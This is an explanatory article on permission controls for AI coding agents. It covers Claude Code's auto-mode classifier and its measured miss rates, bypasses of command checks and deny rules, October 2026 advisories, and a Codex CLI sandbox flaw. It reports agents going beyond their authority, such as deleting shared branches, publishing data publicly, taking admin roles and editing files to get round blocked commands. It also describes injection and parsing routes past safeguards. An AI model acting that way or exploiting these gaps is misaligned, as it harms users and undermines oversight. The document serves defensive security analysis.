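Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. Anthropic says that from version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that use its configuration for US health-privacy law, where they still start in Manual mode.

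Suppose a user asks Claude to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code repository. Claude lists the branches, then proposes to delete several from the shared server. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which Claude Code handles such calls. The user's permission rules come first, and a matching deny, ask or narrow allow rule usually decides the call. Next, Claude Code approves most read-only actions, such as the listing, and most file edits in the working directory without consulting the classifier, except edits to certain protected files such as its own configuration. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including the deletion, other shell commands that change something, web requests and calls to external tools.

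The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the tool calls so far, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations so that Claude cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the results of the calls because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. As a result, the classifier lacks some relevant evidence. For example, if Claude cancels a job by number, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from a query or Claude made it up. Claude Code now supplies a few facts separately, such as whether a repository holds uncommitted work that a command would discard.

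The classifier reviews calls in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check, which is instructed to err towards blocking and clears most calls. If it flags a call, the model examines the same material again and reasons before answering. According to Anthropic, some prohibitions are absolute, while others don't apply if the action falls under a listed exception or the user has specifically described it. The request "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, but "clean up the repo" does not. In the example, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

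Claude then gets a notice of the block and either looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before Claude reads them.

While in auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules that amount to permission to run any code, such as a rule for the whole shell or a wildcard rule for an interpreter. These rules would otherwise let the commands that could do the most damage skip the classifier. Anthropic concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete. Narrow allow rules stay in force, and Anthropic warns that they can still let a destructive argument through without review. An optional setting suspends every shell allow rule in auto mode.

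After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user. Approving the action resumes auto mode. The hard cases go back to a human reviewer, and Yan's second group suggests that people may approve many of them. Some automated runs have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run at the limit, but Anthropic documents a later behaviour in which the action does not run and Claude continues the task. If the classifier or Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it, whereas it lets an action proceed when an ordinary hook fails.

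### Measured error rates

Anthropic published the first error rates in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Since then, its rules have changed many times, and it now runs on Sonnet 5 by default.

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
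| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked Claude to clean up a pull request, the classifier treated this as permission to force-push. Changes to the classifier's instructions had not fixed the problem without unacceptable drawbacks.

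Anthropic reported three further tests in August. One compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions. It used real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Unlike the tester study, this test covered real work. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

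In another test, Apollo Research, a UK company that evaluates AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, mainly by giving it more context, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate on ordinary traffic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes choices that remain difficult, such as whether to block a risky change when the agent writes it or only when it takes effect.

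Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against the latest Claude models in `bypassPermissions` mode with no additional safeguards, so the classifier had very little left to stop. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result does not show how auto mode would perform against attacks optimised for the models it tested.

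### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Independent researchers found a much higher miss rate on requests whose limits were unclear. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling stale jobs or deleting old files, with permitted and forbidden targets close together. Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81% of the unsafe ones. The researchers stress that this rate is not comparable with the 17% from March, because they built the tasks to test the edge of the user's authority.

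Two faults contributed to that figure. Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it allowed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. The other 93 were edits to files in the project directory, which Anthropic exempts from the classifier because users can review and reverse them through version control. In the test environment, though, some project files recorded the state of live jobs and stored objects. When the expected command was unavailable, Claude edited those files instead, and all 51 unsafe edits went through. This is a failure of complete mediation, which a better classifier would not have fixed because the edits never reached it.

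In a later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on Claude Code 2.1.311 and two other agents. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. It may have done badly because the limits on what the agent could do were often missing from both the request and the results of earlier calls. Across the three products, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke a limit that appeared in neither, such as a rule to delete only the user's own files.

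Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose objects the agent could change, in which environment and for which component. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false blocks fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the tasks with these statements, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The statements came from the answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be. The sample was also small, at 24 actions, and Claude Code missed between 10 and 16 of them when the checks were repeated with the original requests.

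Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the classifier reduced misses from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to perform any of the second-stage reviews and Claude Code treated each refusal as a block. On another set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

These results are the best argument for asking the user, who knows what the request meant and can recognise a colleague's file. The user loses that advantage if they don't read the prompt or if it doesn't name the file's owner.

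### Which decisions to leave to a classifier

The argument for a classifier is that the danger of some actions depends on context. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped both actions. A fixed rule could ban the site or the role, but employees may need them for other work. The actions were wrong because they differed from what the user had requested, and a rule about command text cannot express that difference.

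The argument against relying on the classifier alone is that it sometimes permits actions it should block. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but notes that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Willison wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results and doubts that any classifier could catch a malicious software package that looks like part of ordinary project setup. An agent that tries another route after each block also gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake.

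Anthropic has added hard denies for actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. The built-in one covers sending code or secrets to outside parties. To take such an action, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. For these actions, the classifier can no longer misjudge consent, the mistake that caused most of the misses in March, but it must still recognise that an action falls into the category. Users can add their own hard denies in plain language, but Anthropic warns that their list replaces the built-in rule unless it includes a marker that stands for the defaults.

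Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule in managed settings for actions that must never run. Claude Code applies the rule before the classifier, and no one's stated intent can override it. Anthropic also recommends deny rules for limits that a user sets in conversation. The classifier will enforce an instruction such as "don't push", but it rereads the conversation each time, and the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. A deny rule persists, but it depends on matching text. A sandbox avoids that dependence but cannot distinguish a wanted upload from an unwanted one to the same permitted host.

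Some companies combine these controls. In Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), a collection of customer accounts that Anthropic published, engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use auto mode but deny the most dangerous commands outright. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, turns auto mode off when working on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand.

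Anthropic likewise recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice depends on reviewers being more attentive than the testers in the study were. Someone who switches to manual review for one short, risky job may well be, but the testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

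## Command checks that missed what was run

Permission rules, classifiers and users all evaluate a description of an action before the shell or operating system carries out the action itself. Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers and vendors published a long series of flaws in which that description was wrong or no check took place. Many of them concern Claude Code, partly because Anthropic publishes detailed release notes, so the number of known flaws is a poor basis for comparing products.

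### Deny rules and symbolic links

Suppose a user forbids Claude Code to read a file of passwords, and the project folder contains a symbolic link to that file under another name. Before version 1.0.120, Claude Code ignored such links when it checked deny rules. The link's path did not match the rule, so Claude Code allowed the call, and the operating system followed the link and opened the password file. Such a link may be there for an ordinary reason, since developers often use links to share one file between projects.

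GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), an entry in a public database of security advisories, lists the notice's date as October 3, 2025 and the flaw's severity as 6.5 out of 10, or medium. The score reflects a serious loss of confidentiality but no damage to data. Installations that update automatically received the fix.

The user's decision and rule were both correct, but Claude Code compared names when the user cared about the file, much as the web server in OASIS's example compared spellings of an address. Allow rules had the reverse problem, because a link inside a permitted folder could lead out of it. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records a fix on April 1, 2026, which made allow rules for reading and editing under an absolute path check the link's target as well as the requested path.

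A symbolic link can also mislead the person approving an action. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* that the security company Wiz had found a symbolic-link flaw that bypassed the approval step in all six assistants. In *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, a November article for the Korean news site Wikitree, 송 (2026) described a researcher's complaint about Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor. The extension's approval window could show a path that seemed to lie in the working folder but led outside it, so even an attentive user could approve a write to the wrong file. The researcher said Anthropic had strengthened the command-line version, closed the report as informational and left the extension unpatched as of version 2.1.322.

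### The limit of 50 subcommands

After Claude Code's source code leaked, the security firm Adversa found a limit in how it checks shell commands. SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* reports that if one line chained more than 50 commands, Claude Code asked the user for permission even when a deny rule should have blocked one of them. The limit was apparently meant to save computation, since CSO Online's *Claude Code is still vulnerable to an attack Anthropic has already fixed* (2026) describes the analysis that Claude Code skipped beyond the fiftieth command as compute-intensive.

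Asking the user to approve a command after an incomplete check gives them a chance to allow something they had already prohibited with a deny rule. CSO Online points out that a user who assumes the rules still apply may approve without thinking. In Anthropic's own study, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and those were short enough to read. A line of more than 50 commands is much harder to review.

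Falling back to a question matters more when no user is present. IT Brief New Zealand's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (2026) notes that many production environments, such as the automated pipelines that build and test software, rely on automatic approval. A denial would block the command in any of these environments, but a question blocks it only if the run treats no answer as a refusal. If a script approves every request, or the operator has turned prompts off, the command runs. A deny rule that should hold in every mode then holds only in some, and it gives the least protection to operators who wrote it for unattended runs.

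Press reports say version 2.1.90, released on April 1, 2026, fixed the flaw. VPN Central's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* quotes a phrase from that version's release notes, "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation". But in the changelog, that phrase ends a line about permission checks for the PowerShell tool, and Adversa's finding concerned the separate tool for Bash, the usual shell on Linux. CSO Online still described Claude Code as vulnerable on April 3, and SC Media reported that Anthropic had not yet put its fix, based on the tree-sitter parser, into public builds.

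The most closely related changelog entries for Bash came later. Version 2.1.98, released on April 9, stopped Claude Code from downgrading denials to prompts for certain piped commands, in which one program's output feeds the next. It also fixed compound commands that had skipped mandatory prompts in auto mode and `bypassPermissions` mode, so before that release the user might not have been asked at all. A day later, version 2.1.101 stopped a hook's "ask" from replacing a denial. Neither these entries nor any others up to April 18 mention a limit on the number of subcommands. The changelog shows that Anthropic fixed several ways a denial could turn into a prompt, but it doesn't identify a version that fixed this one. Anthropic's later documentation says that one forbidden part is enough to block a chained command, which suggests that Anthropic did fix it.

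In November, Anthropic added `denyInsteadOfPrompting`, a setting for unattended work. It makes Claude Code deny any call that would otherwise trigger a prompt, then continue the turn. An incomplete check therefore fails closed, but only if it would otherwise have led to a prompt.

Anthropic and a blogger who reported a related gap disagree about how much protection deny rules should provide. In a March 2026 reply quoted in spitfirecowboy's *0008 the receipt was lying*, Anthropic called the rules "a convenience mechanism to constrain well-intentioned agent actions" and recommended the operating system or a sandbox for hard limits. The blogger answers that the report involved no attacker. Claude had chained commands in its usual way, and the rules had not fully checked the result. The objection is fair, because Anthropic itself describes the rules as a way to constrain well-intentioned agents.

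### Five advisories in October 2026

Between October 13 and 16, 2026, advisories appeared for four coding agents and one kit for building agents. Cornelißen (2026) compares them in *Coding-Agenten*, written for the German site KIberblick.

| Product | Advisory | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | CVE-2026-109429, mid-October | high, 8.8 | version 2.25.4, September 12 |
| Roo Code | CVE-2026-110202, mid-October | high, 8.8 | none |
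| JetBrains Junie CLI | CVE-2026-111091, mid-October | high, 7.8 | version 26.8.3, release date not stated |
| Z.ai ZCode | CVE-2026-88755, mid-October | high, 7.8 | unclear; version 3.11.2.6792 is affected |
| Claude Agent SDK for Python | CVE-2026-96620, October 16 | critical | version 0.2.121, July 17 |

Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, parses a shell command before deciding whether it needs approval. The parser treated part of the text as plain data, but Bash could run that part as a command. Vibe therefore approved the line as a single harmless command from its allowed list and ran the hidden command as well.

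Roo Code, an extension for code editors, simplified the command text before comparing it with its list. It removed redirections, which send a program's output to a file or elsewhere, because they usually don't affect which program runs. Its pattern for finding them was too broad and also removed a symbol that changed how Bash read the rest of the line. Roo Code checked the shortened text but gave Bash the original. The flaw matters only if the user has turned on automatic command approval, but then hostile text in a repository file can be enough to trigger it.

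Roo Code's users will not get a fix. The last version came out on May 15, 2026, and its repository became a read-only archive the next day. People can still install and run the extension, but Cornelißen advises users to move to a maintained tool. He mentions that development continues on Cline, which Roo Code is based on, and on Kilo Code, which is based on Roo Code.

Junie CLI and ZCode could start MCP servers named in an untrusted project's settings because they had no approval step. JetBrains, which makes Junie, has published little beyond that. According to the person who reported the ZCode flaw, when a user opened a folder, ZCode connected to every server the project listed, and for local servers it directly executed the command in the project's settings. Opening a downloaded project could therefore run a stranger's program. In the reporter's demonstration, a server's description of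 its tools also led the agent to send ZCode's stored credentials to an outside server.

Other agents have had the same defect. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the coding tool Cursor ran commands from a repository before asking whether the user trusted that repository. Cursor fixed this within three days and then closed the report as informative. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports eight flaws in seven agents that let a received repository run commands through the settings of Git, the version-control program. Four of the flaws had no patch when the article appeared in September. Rules about tool calls do not apply in these cases because the model does not propose the commands.

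Claude Code asks before it uses MCP servers from a project's own settings, but only in interactive sessions. Cornelißen reports from Anthropic's documentation that Claude Code cannot ask in non-interactive runs or in sessions started through the Agent SDK, and loads the servers anyway. This differs from an incomplete command check, where the danger of an unattended run was that something might answer the prompt automatically.

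The Agent SDK for Python had a different flaw. A developer can resume an earlier session by supplying its identifier, which the SDK passed unchecked to Claude Code's command-line program. The program could parse a specially formed identifier as one of its own options, including one that defines an MCP server to start. Whoever chose the identifier could then run commands outside the SDK's permissions. The flaw was rated critical, but it exposed only applications that accepted identifiers from outside, for example through a web address or a form.

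The advisory for the SDK came out three months after its fix, and the advisory for Vibe came out one month after its fix. Anyone who updated routinely in the meantime had the fix before the flaw was public. A company that installs updates only in response to an advisory ran the vulnerable version for longer and could not have known it was vulnerable.

### Why a command's text is a poor guide

Bash transforms a line before running it. It works out where each command begins and ends, then replaces variables with their values, runs any nested commands and inserts their output, expands wildcards into the names of matching files, and removes quotation marks. After these steps, it starts a program with the resulting arguments. Each step can change what the line does, and several depend on information that isn't in the line, such as the values of variables and the names of files.

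A command that deletes whatever folder a variable names has the same text whether the variable holds a temporary folder or the user's home directory. A checker could look up the value, but an earlier command on the same line may change it first. To account for that, the checker would have to trace the effects of each earlier command, which amounts to imitating the shell. There is no complete solution, because a shell line can be an arbitrary program and no procedure can determine in advance what every program will do.

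A harness that approves commands by their text in practice reimplements part of the shell. Wherever its version differs from the real shell, the harness can approve one action and run another. Claude Code has had such errors at several of the steps above. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) describes a parsing error that let an untrusted command run without the confirmation prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), published in December, describes errors in handling how shells separate words and how programs abbreviate options. Because of these errors, Claude Code could classify a command as read-only when it could execute arbitrary code. To exploit either flaw, an attacker would first have to get hostile text into what the model reads.

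Zsh, the default shell on a Mac, accepts a way of overwriting files that Claude Code's Bash validator parsed incorrectly. As a result, versions before 2.0.74 could write outside the working directory without asking, according to Vulners' *EUVD-2026-5156*. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) records that a rule denying access to files in the home folder did not apply when a command referred to that folder through a variable. Anthropic fixed this in June 2026.

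When a harness shows an approval dialog, a person also has to read the command. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (2026) lists two separate repairs from August, one for commands with text hidden from the permission check and another for commands in which tabs or invisible characters hid text from the dialog. Fixing the first would not have fixed the second, since a harness can parse a command correctly and still show the user only part of it.

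### A gate that judges actions

A policy gate can judge a structured record of an action instead of the command's text. Jing (2026) tests such a gate in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*. The record gives the operation, its arguments, the program's identity and the files affected, and the gate returns ALLOW, ASK or DENY. Jing, an independent researcher, built the gate for Windows in an earlier study and moved it to Linux for this one.

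A separate component, the realiser, converts each command into a record. If a line contains a pipeline, a nested command or another construct whose effects the realiser cannot list in advance, it marks the action as undecidable. It splits sequences of commands and submits each part to the gate, and one denial is enough to deny the whole sequence. An agent can also skip the realiser by submitting a structured request directly.

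The gate then applies seven rules. The first is to fail closed if the record is unusable or the gate hits an error. The rules about files depend on which zone a file is in, such as the agent's working area or a protected area, not on the file's name. The gate follows symbolic links before it decides the zone, so it would have caught the link to the password file. An approval produces a credential that works once, and only for the same operation, arguments and file contents. If the file behind a name changes after the approval, the credential is no longer valid, which addresses the check-then-use error.

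Jing first ran 61 fixed test cases twice, with and without a statement of which files the agent intended to touch. The gate decided all 61 correctly both times. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same person wrote the cases and the rules, so Jing also deliberately introduced 50 errors into the gate, one at a time, to check whether the tests would catch them. They caught 46, or 92%. Three of the four undetected errors revealed gaps in the tests. One of these was a failure to follow symbolic links in the statement of intended files, which is similar to Claude Code's flaw from 2025. Whether the tests caught the fourth error depended on which files existed on the test machine, and deleting one decoy file raised the score to 94%.

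A harder test used 216 cases converted from the Windows study. The gate allowed 30 that should have been refused according to the original study, although Jing had predicted it would allow none. Jing attributes 20 of these to the conversion, which had, for example, turned a protected file into one inside the working area. The other ten come from a real difference between the two systems: the Windows rules protected certain folders by name, and the Linux gate has no equivalent. Another translated rule found a protected folder through a variable name. Windows ignores case in these names and Linux does not, so on Linux the rule pointed to a different folder or to none.

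Jing connected the gate to the program that runs commands so that its decisions would be enforced, then tried 65 scripts, 57 harmful and eight harmless.

| What stood between the script and the machine | Harmful scripts that took effect | Harmless scripts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| no gate | 25 | 0 |
| gate, blocking DENY | 0 | 0 |
| gate, blocking DENY and ASK | 0 | 8 |
| the same, with template lines removed first | 0 | 0 |
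| AppArmor, a Linux access-control system, with the gate's policy | 8 | 0 |

The drawback of the stricter setting in the third row came from comments and standard lines at the start of each script. These lines did nothing, but the gate returned ASK for them because they had no target it could identify. Once Jing removed them, the stricter setting had no drawback. The gate also had to receive the contents of each script. If it had received only the command that starts the script, it would have had only a file name to judge, as a permission rule that allows Python does.

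At one point, Jing's realiser ignored the error that Bash reported for a script with broken syntax and passed on an empty list of arguments. The gate found no target in the list, so it allowed the script. Jing then changed the realiser to report the failure, and the script was refused. XACML's default has the same weakness when it treats a missing credit record as an empty one.

The other mistake was a reasonable attempt to reduce unnecessary reviews. A rule required a person to review every action without an identifiable target, and Jing relaxed it for commands that only print text. A deletion then got through because a stray space had kept the realiser from identifying the folder to be deleted. The rule had been catching the realiser's errors as well as doing its intended job. Jing restored the protection by no longer relaxing the rule for commands whose arguments look like a path.

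The gate covers only files, so it cannot check network requests. It handles each command in a sequence separately, so it ignores variables set by earlier commands. It can recognise a renamed copy of a program from its contents, but somebody has to maintain the list of programs to recognise. All the results come from one author's machine and test cases, and nobody else has reproduced them yet.

Jing also sent a set of cases to three models through an outside service to see how they would decide. In 99 cases that the gate denied for reasons unrelated to the platform, the models most often chose to execute immediately in 24%, 4% and 53% of cases, respectively, and usually asked a person in the rest. The service provided no proof of which models had answered, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular product.

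### Comparing the remedies

Vendors have most often responded with better parsing, which does prevent errors. In April 2026, Claude Code began matching deny rules against commands behind more kinds of wrapper, so users' existing rules covered more commands without being rewritten. But Mistral Vibe already used a proper Bash parser, from the same tree-sitter family that Anthropic had chosen for its internal fix, and the hidden command still passed because Bash interpreted the text again while running it. Parsing the grammar of a line does not by itself reproduce those later steps.

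Failing closed helps only when the checker can detect that it has not fully analysed a command. Claude Code, for example, prompts when a command breaks off after an operator, a behaviour that Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) dates to version 2.1.246. Claude Code could also have refused lines that exceeded its subcommand limit, since it could count the commands. The checks in Vibe and Roo Code finished and returned a definite Permit with no sign of uncertainty, so failing closed would have changed nothing. Failing closed also becomes more disruptive the more often analysis fails. Agents chain and nest commands all the time, so a harness that refused every line it could not fully analyse would block a good deal of ordinary work.

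A harness can avoid the second reading by offering structured tools instead of shell text. A tool that moves a file takes two paths, which the harness passes to the operating system without using a shell, so there are no variables or nested commands to misjudge. The Agent SDK lost this advantage when it put the session identifier, until then a separate, well-defined value, on a command line, where another program interpreted it again. Structured tools can still misjudge what a path refers to, as when Claude Code's file tools took a single path and missed the symbolic link. In Jing's system, the realiser and the structured channel at first interpreted one field differently, and the gate returned opposite decisions for the same request.

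Structured tools also have a practical limit, because a structured request to run a project's tests still runs whatever code the tests contain. Removing the shell would make a coding agent easier to check but much less useful, since developers want it to run tests, compilers and scripts. A sensible design would use structured tools for common operations such as reading, editing and moving files, and keep the shell for everything else, with tighter restrictions.

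That boundary has to be lower down, where the operating system handles the file or connection. It would have contained most of the misread commands, just as the sandbox covers most of what a rule denying curl misses. It would have helped with Junie CLI and ZCode only if the agent also started its MCP servers inside the boundary, which Claude Code's own sandbox does not do for local servers. For Junie CLI and ZCode, the direct remedy is to ask before starting anything a project supplies, and to refuse when nobody can answer.

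In Jing's test, AppArmor, which works at a lower layer, stopped 17 of the 25 scripts that had taken effect without a gate. The gate stopped all eight that AppArmor let through. A list of permitted locations cannot let an agent use a folder and also stop it from destroying the contents. Making that distinction requires checking the action as well as the location.

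## Codex CLI: a sandbox boundary taken from the model's output

A sandbox can also have the wrong list of permitted locations. This happened in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, which runs on the user's own computer. Codex had the operating system restrict each command's writes to a workspace, but some versions let the model influence which folder counted as the workspace. OpenAI's notice of September 19, 2025, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), credits Tzanko Matev of Codetracer with reporting the flaw. *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, from the US government's database of software flaws (NVD), rates the flaw's severity as high, at 8.6 out of 10.

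The flaw affected versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, and OpenAI fixed it in 0.39.0. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists version 0.169.1 for November 18, 2026, so only very old installations still have the flaw.

### One folder used for two purposes

Every program runs in a working directory, the folder where it looks for files it refers to by name alone. When the model proposes a command, it can also propose a working directory, perhaps because a project's tests run only from a certain subfolder. Codex also needed to know the root of the workspace, the folder the command could write in. In the message accompanying the fix, preserved in OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2025), Michael Bolin explains that the macOS and Linux sandbox functions each took a single folder for both purposes, which needed separate values. The code reused the model's proposed working directory as the workspace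 root, which let the model set the sandbox boundary without anyone having to decide that it should.

Suppose a user opens Codex on a project in folder A, and the user's tax records are in folder B, elsewhere on the disk. The model proposes a command and gives B as the command's working directory. The cause might be a mix-up between two paths or a hostile instruction in a file the model read.

| Action by the command | What the sandbox should have permitted | What the flawed versions could permit |
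|---|---|---|
| start in B | yes | yes |
| read files in B | yes | yes |
| change files in B | no | yes |
| connect to the network | no | no |

The flaw affected writing, since Codex by default already lets commands read files almost anywhere. The model could name another folder for its next command, so the sandbox no longer kept writes within a fixed area. OpenAI's notice describes the result as arbitrary file writes and command execution wherever the Codex process had permission, which for most people means their whole user account.

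The operating system correctly held the command to the boundary it received, like the register in Saltzer and Schroeder's example. In Codex, however, the model had helped to set the boundary that was supposed to confine it, so the sandbox also failed Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

The user probably got no approval prompt, which would have been a second chance to stop the write. OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* documentation from late August 2025 describes a default mode in which Codex could read files, make edits and run commands in the working directory without asking. A user would naturally take "the working directory" to mean A. But once Codex had treated B as the workspace, a change to B was inside the boundary, so Codex had no reason to ask.

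### How OpenAI separated the two folders

Version 0.39.0 bases the sandbox boundary on the folder where the user started the session. Codex also canonicalises that path (reduces it to one definite form by following symbolic links and resolving steps such as "up one folder") and then validates it. Resolving the path guards against the kind of mismatch that let symbolic links defeat Claude Code's deny rules. The model can still choose where a command starts. In the example, the command would start in B and could read the files there, but could not change them unless somebody approved running it outside the sandbox.

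Bolin committed the change on September 18, with a test that Codex keeps the two folders apart. The release notes, as reproduced in NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.39.0*, list it under its technical title, alongside a new review command and a few interface fixes. Someone who read only those notes would have had little reason to hurry and would have missed the notice's instruction to update immediately.

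Keeping the folders separate took further work. In March 2026, OpenAI corrected code that derived part of the file policy from the folder named in a request but built the sandbox from another folder. The mismatch could make files that should have been writable read-only, so it caused inconvenience but no breach. In April, according to a later version of OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, Bolin removed the term for the current working directory from the experimental permission settings. The settings also had a term for the project's root folders, and having both made it unclear which folder a permission referred to. Bolin noted that Codex still treated the active working directory as the project's only root, and proposed a follow-up in which a session with no configured roots would get no project-root permissions.

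### Why the network block held

According to OpenAI's notice, the flaw did not affect the restriction on network access. On Linux, the limits on file and network access used different mechanisms. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, describes Landlock, which restricts access to files, and seccomp, which filters the requests a program may make to the operating system. A filter that blocks network requests does so whatever folder the program is in, so the wrong folder could not loosen it.

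The network limit held because its setting did not depend on the folder the model had named. Separate mechanisms can't fully explain this, because on macOS a single framework, Seatbelt, enforced both the network and file limits, and the notice reports no exception for macOS. The file boundary and the approval prompt both relied on the same value for the workspace's location, although they looked like separate controls, so one wrong value could defeat both. Designers who count layers of defence need to check which inputs those layers share.

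The block was useful because a command could already read the tax records in B, and without a connection it couldn't send them anywhere directly. But the block covered only what the command did inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that other tools or users may later execute files that a sandboxed command has written. Some of the 2026 findings affecting Codex arose this way.

OpenAI's later work on Windows shows that a separate control can still be weak. In September 2025, Codex had no Windows sandbox, and users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. David Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first prototype in which Windows itself enforced the limit on writing. Each write had to pass two checks, one on the user's ordinary permissions and one on an identity that only the sandbox used.

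The prototype limited network access much less firmly, through environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. These pointed network tools to a dead address, so many ordinary tools would fail to connect. But a program could ignore the variables and open a connection itself, so Wiesen calls the limit "advisory". OpenAI replaced it with a separate Windows account for offline commands and firewall rules that block the account's outbound traffic. The new design needs administrator rights during setup, which the team had hoped to avoid, but a command can no longer get around the block by ignoring the variables.

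### Who may set a boundary

An enforcement boundary must be set by a value that the confined program cannot influence. The flawed versions of Codex CLI could use the folder the model named as the root of the writable area. The fixed version uses the folder where the user started the session.

A harness can still use some of what the model supplies. For example, it could enforce the overlap of *W*(*s*) and *W*(*m*), so that the model's choice could only shrink the writable area. Claude Code likewise applies a repository's restrictions before the user has trusted the folder.

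Applying the rule means tracing every value that affects the boundary, including those in settings files, and finding out who can change it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex keeps the project's `.codex`, `.agents`, and `.git` folders read-only, even though they are inside the workspace. The `.git` folder holds the project's version history and Git settings. If `.git` is only a pointer to a folder elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too.

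The rule is harder to follow for tools that outside programs supply. Codex always requires approval for a call to an MCP server's tool if the tool's description labels it destructive, even if the description also labels it read-only. But the label comes from whoever wrote the tool, and a destructive tool without that label would not trigger this safeguard.

Even a trusted source can set the boundary too wide. If a user starts Codex in their home folder, the workspace legitimately includes everything they keep there. Codex reduces this risk by checking at launch whether the folder is under version control, which makes mistakes easier to undo. If it isn't, Codex recommends read-only access.

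### Sandbox modes and approval policies

OpenAI's current documentation describes sandboxing and approvals as two settings. The sandbox mode determines what a command can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* defines three common modes.

| Sandbox mode | What Codex can do without approval |
|---|---|
| `read-only` | inspect files, but not edit them or run commands |
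| `workspace-write` | read files, edit within the workspace and run routine commands there, with no network access by default |
| `danger-full-access` | read, write and connect with no sandbox restrictions |

The workspace includes the current folder and temporary folders, and users can add others in their settings. Any program that a command starts inherits the same limits.

Under the approval policy `on-request`, Codex works inside the sandbox and requests approval when it needs to go beyond it, while under `never` it does not request approval. The documentation also describes `untrusted`, which requires approval for any command outside a known-safe set, but according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.149.0-alpha.4* (2026), a test version from August dropped this option.

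Users can combine the two settings freely. With `read-only` and `never`, Codex can only read files and never asks for approval, which suits an unattended automated check. Turning off prompts therefore doesn't remove the sandbox, and Codex has to work within its limits. Full access requires `danger-full-access` and `never` together.

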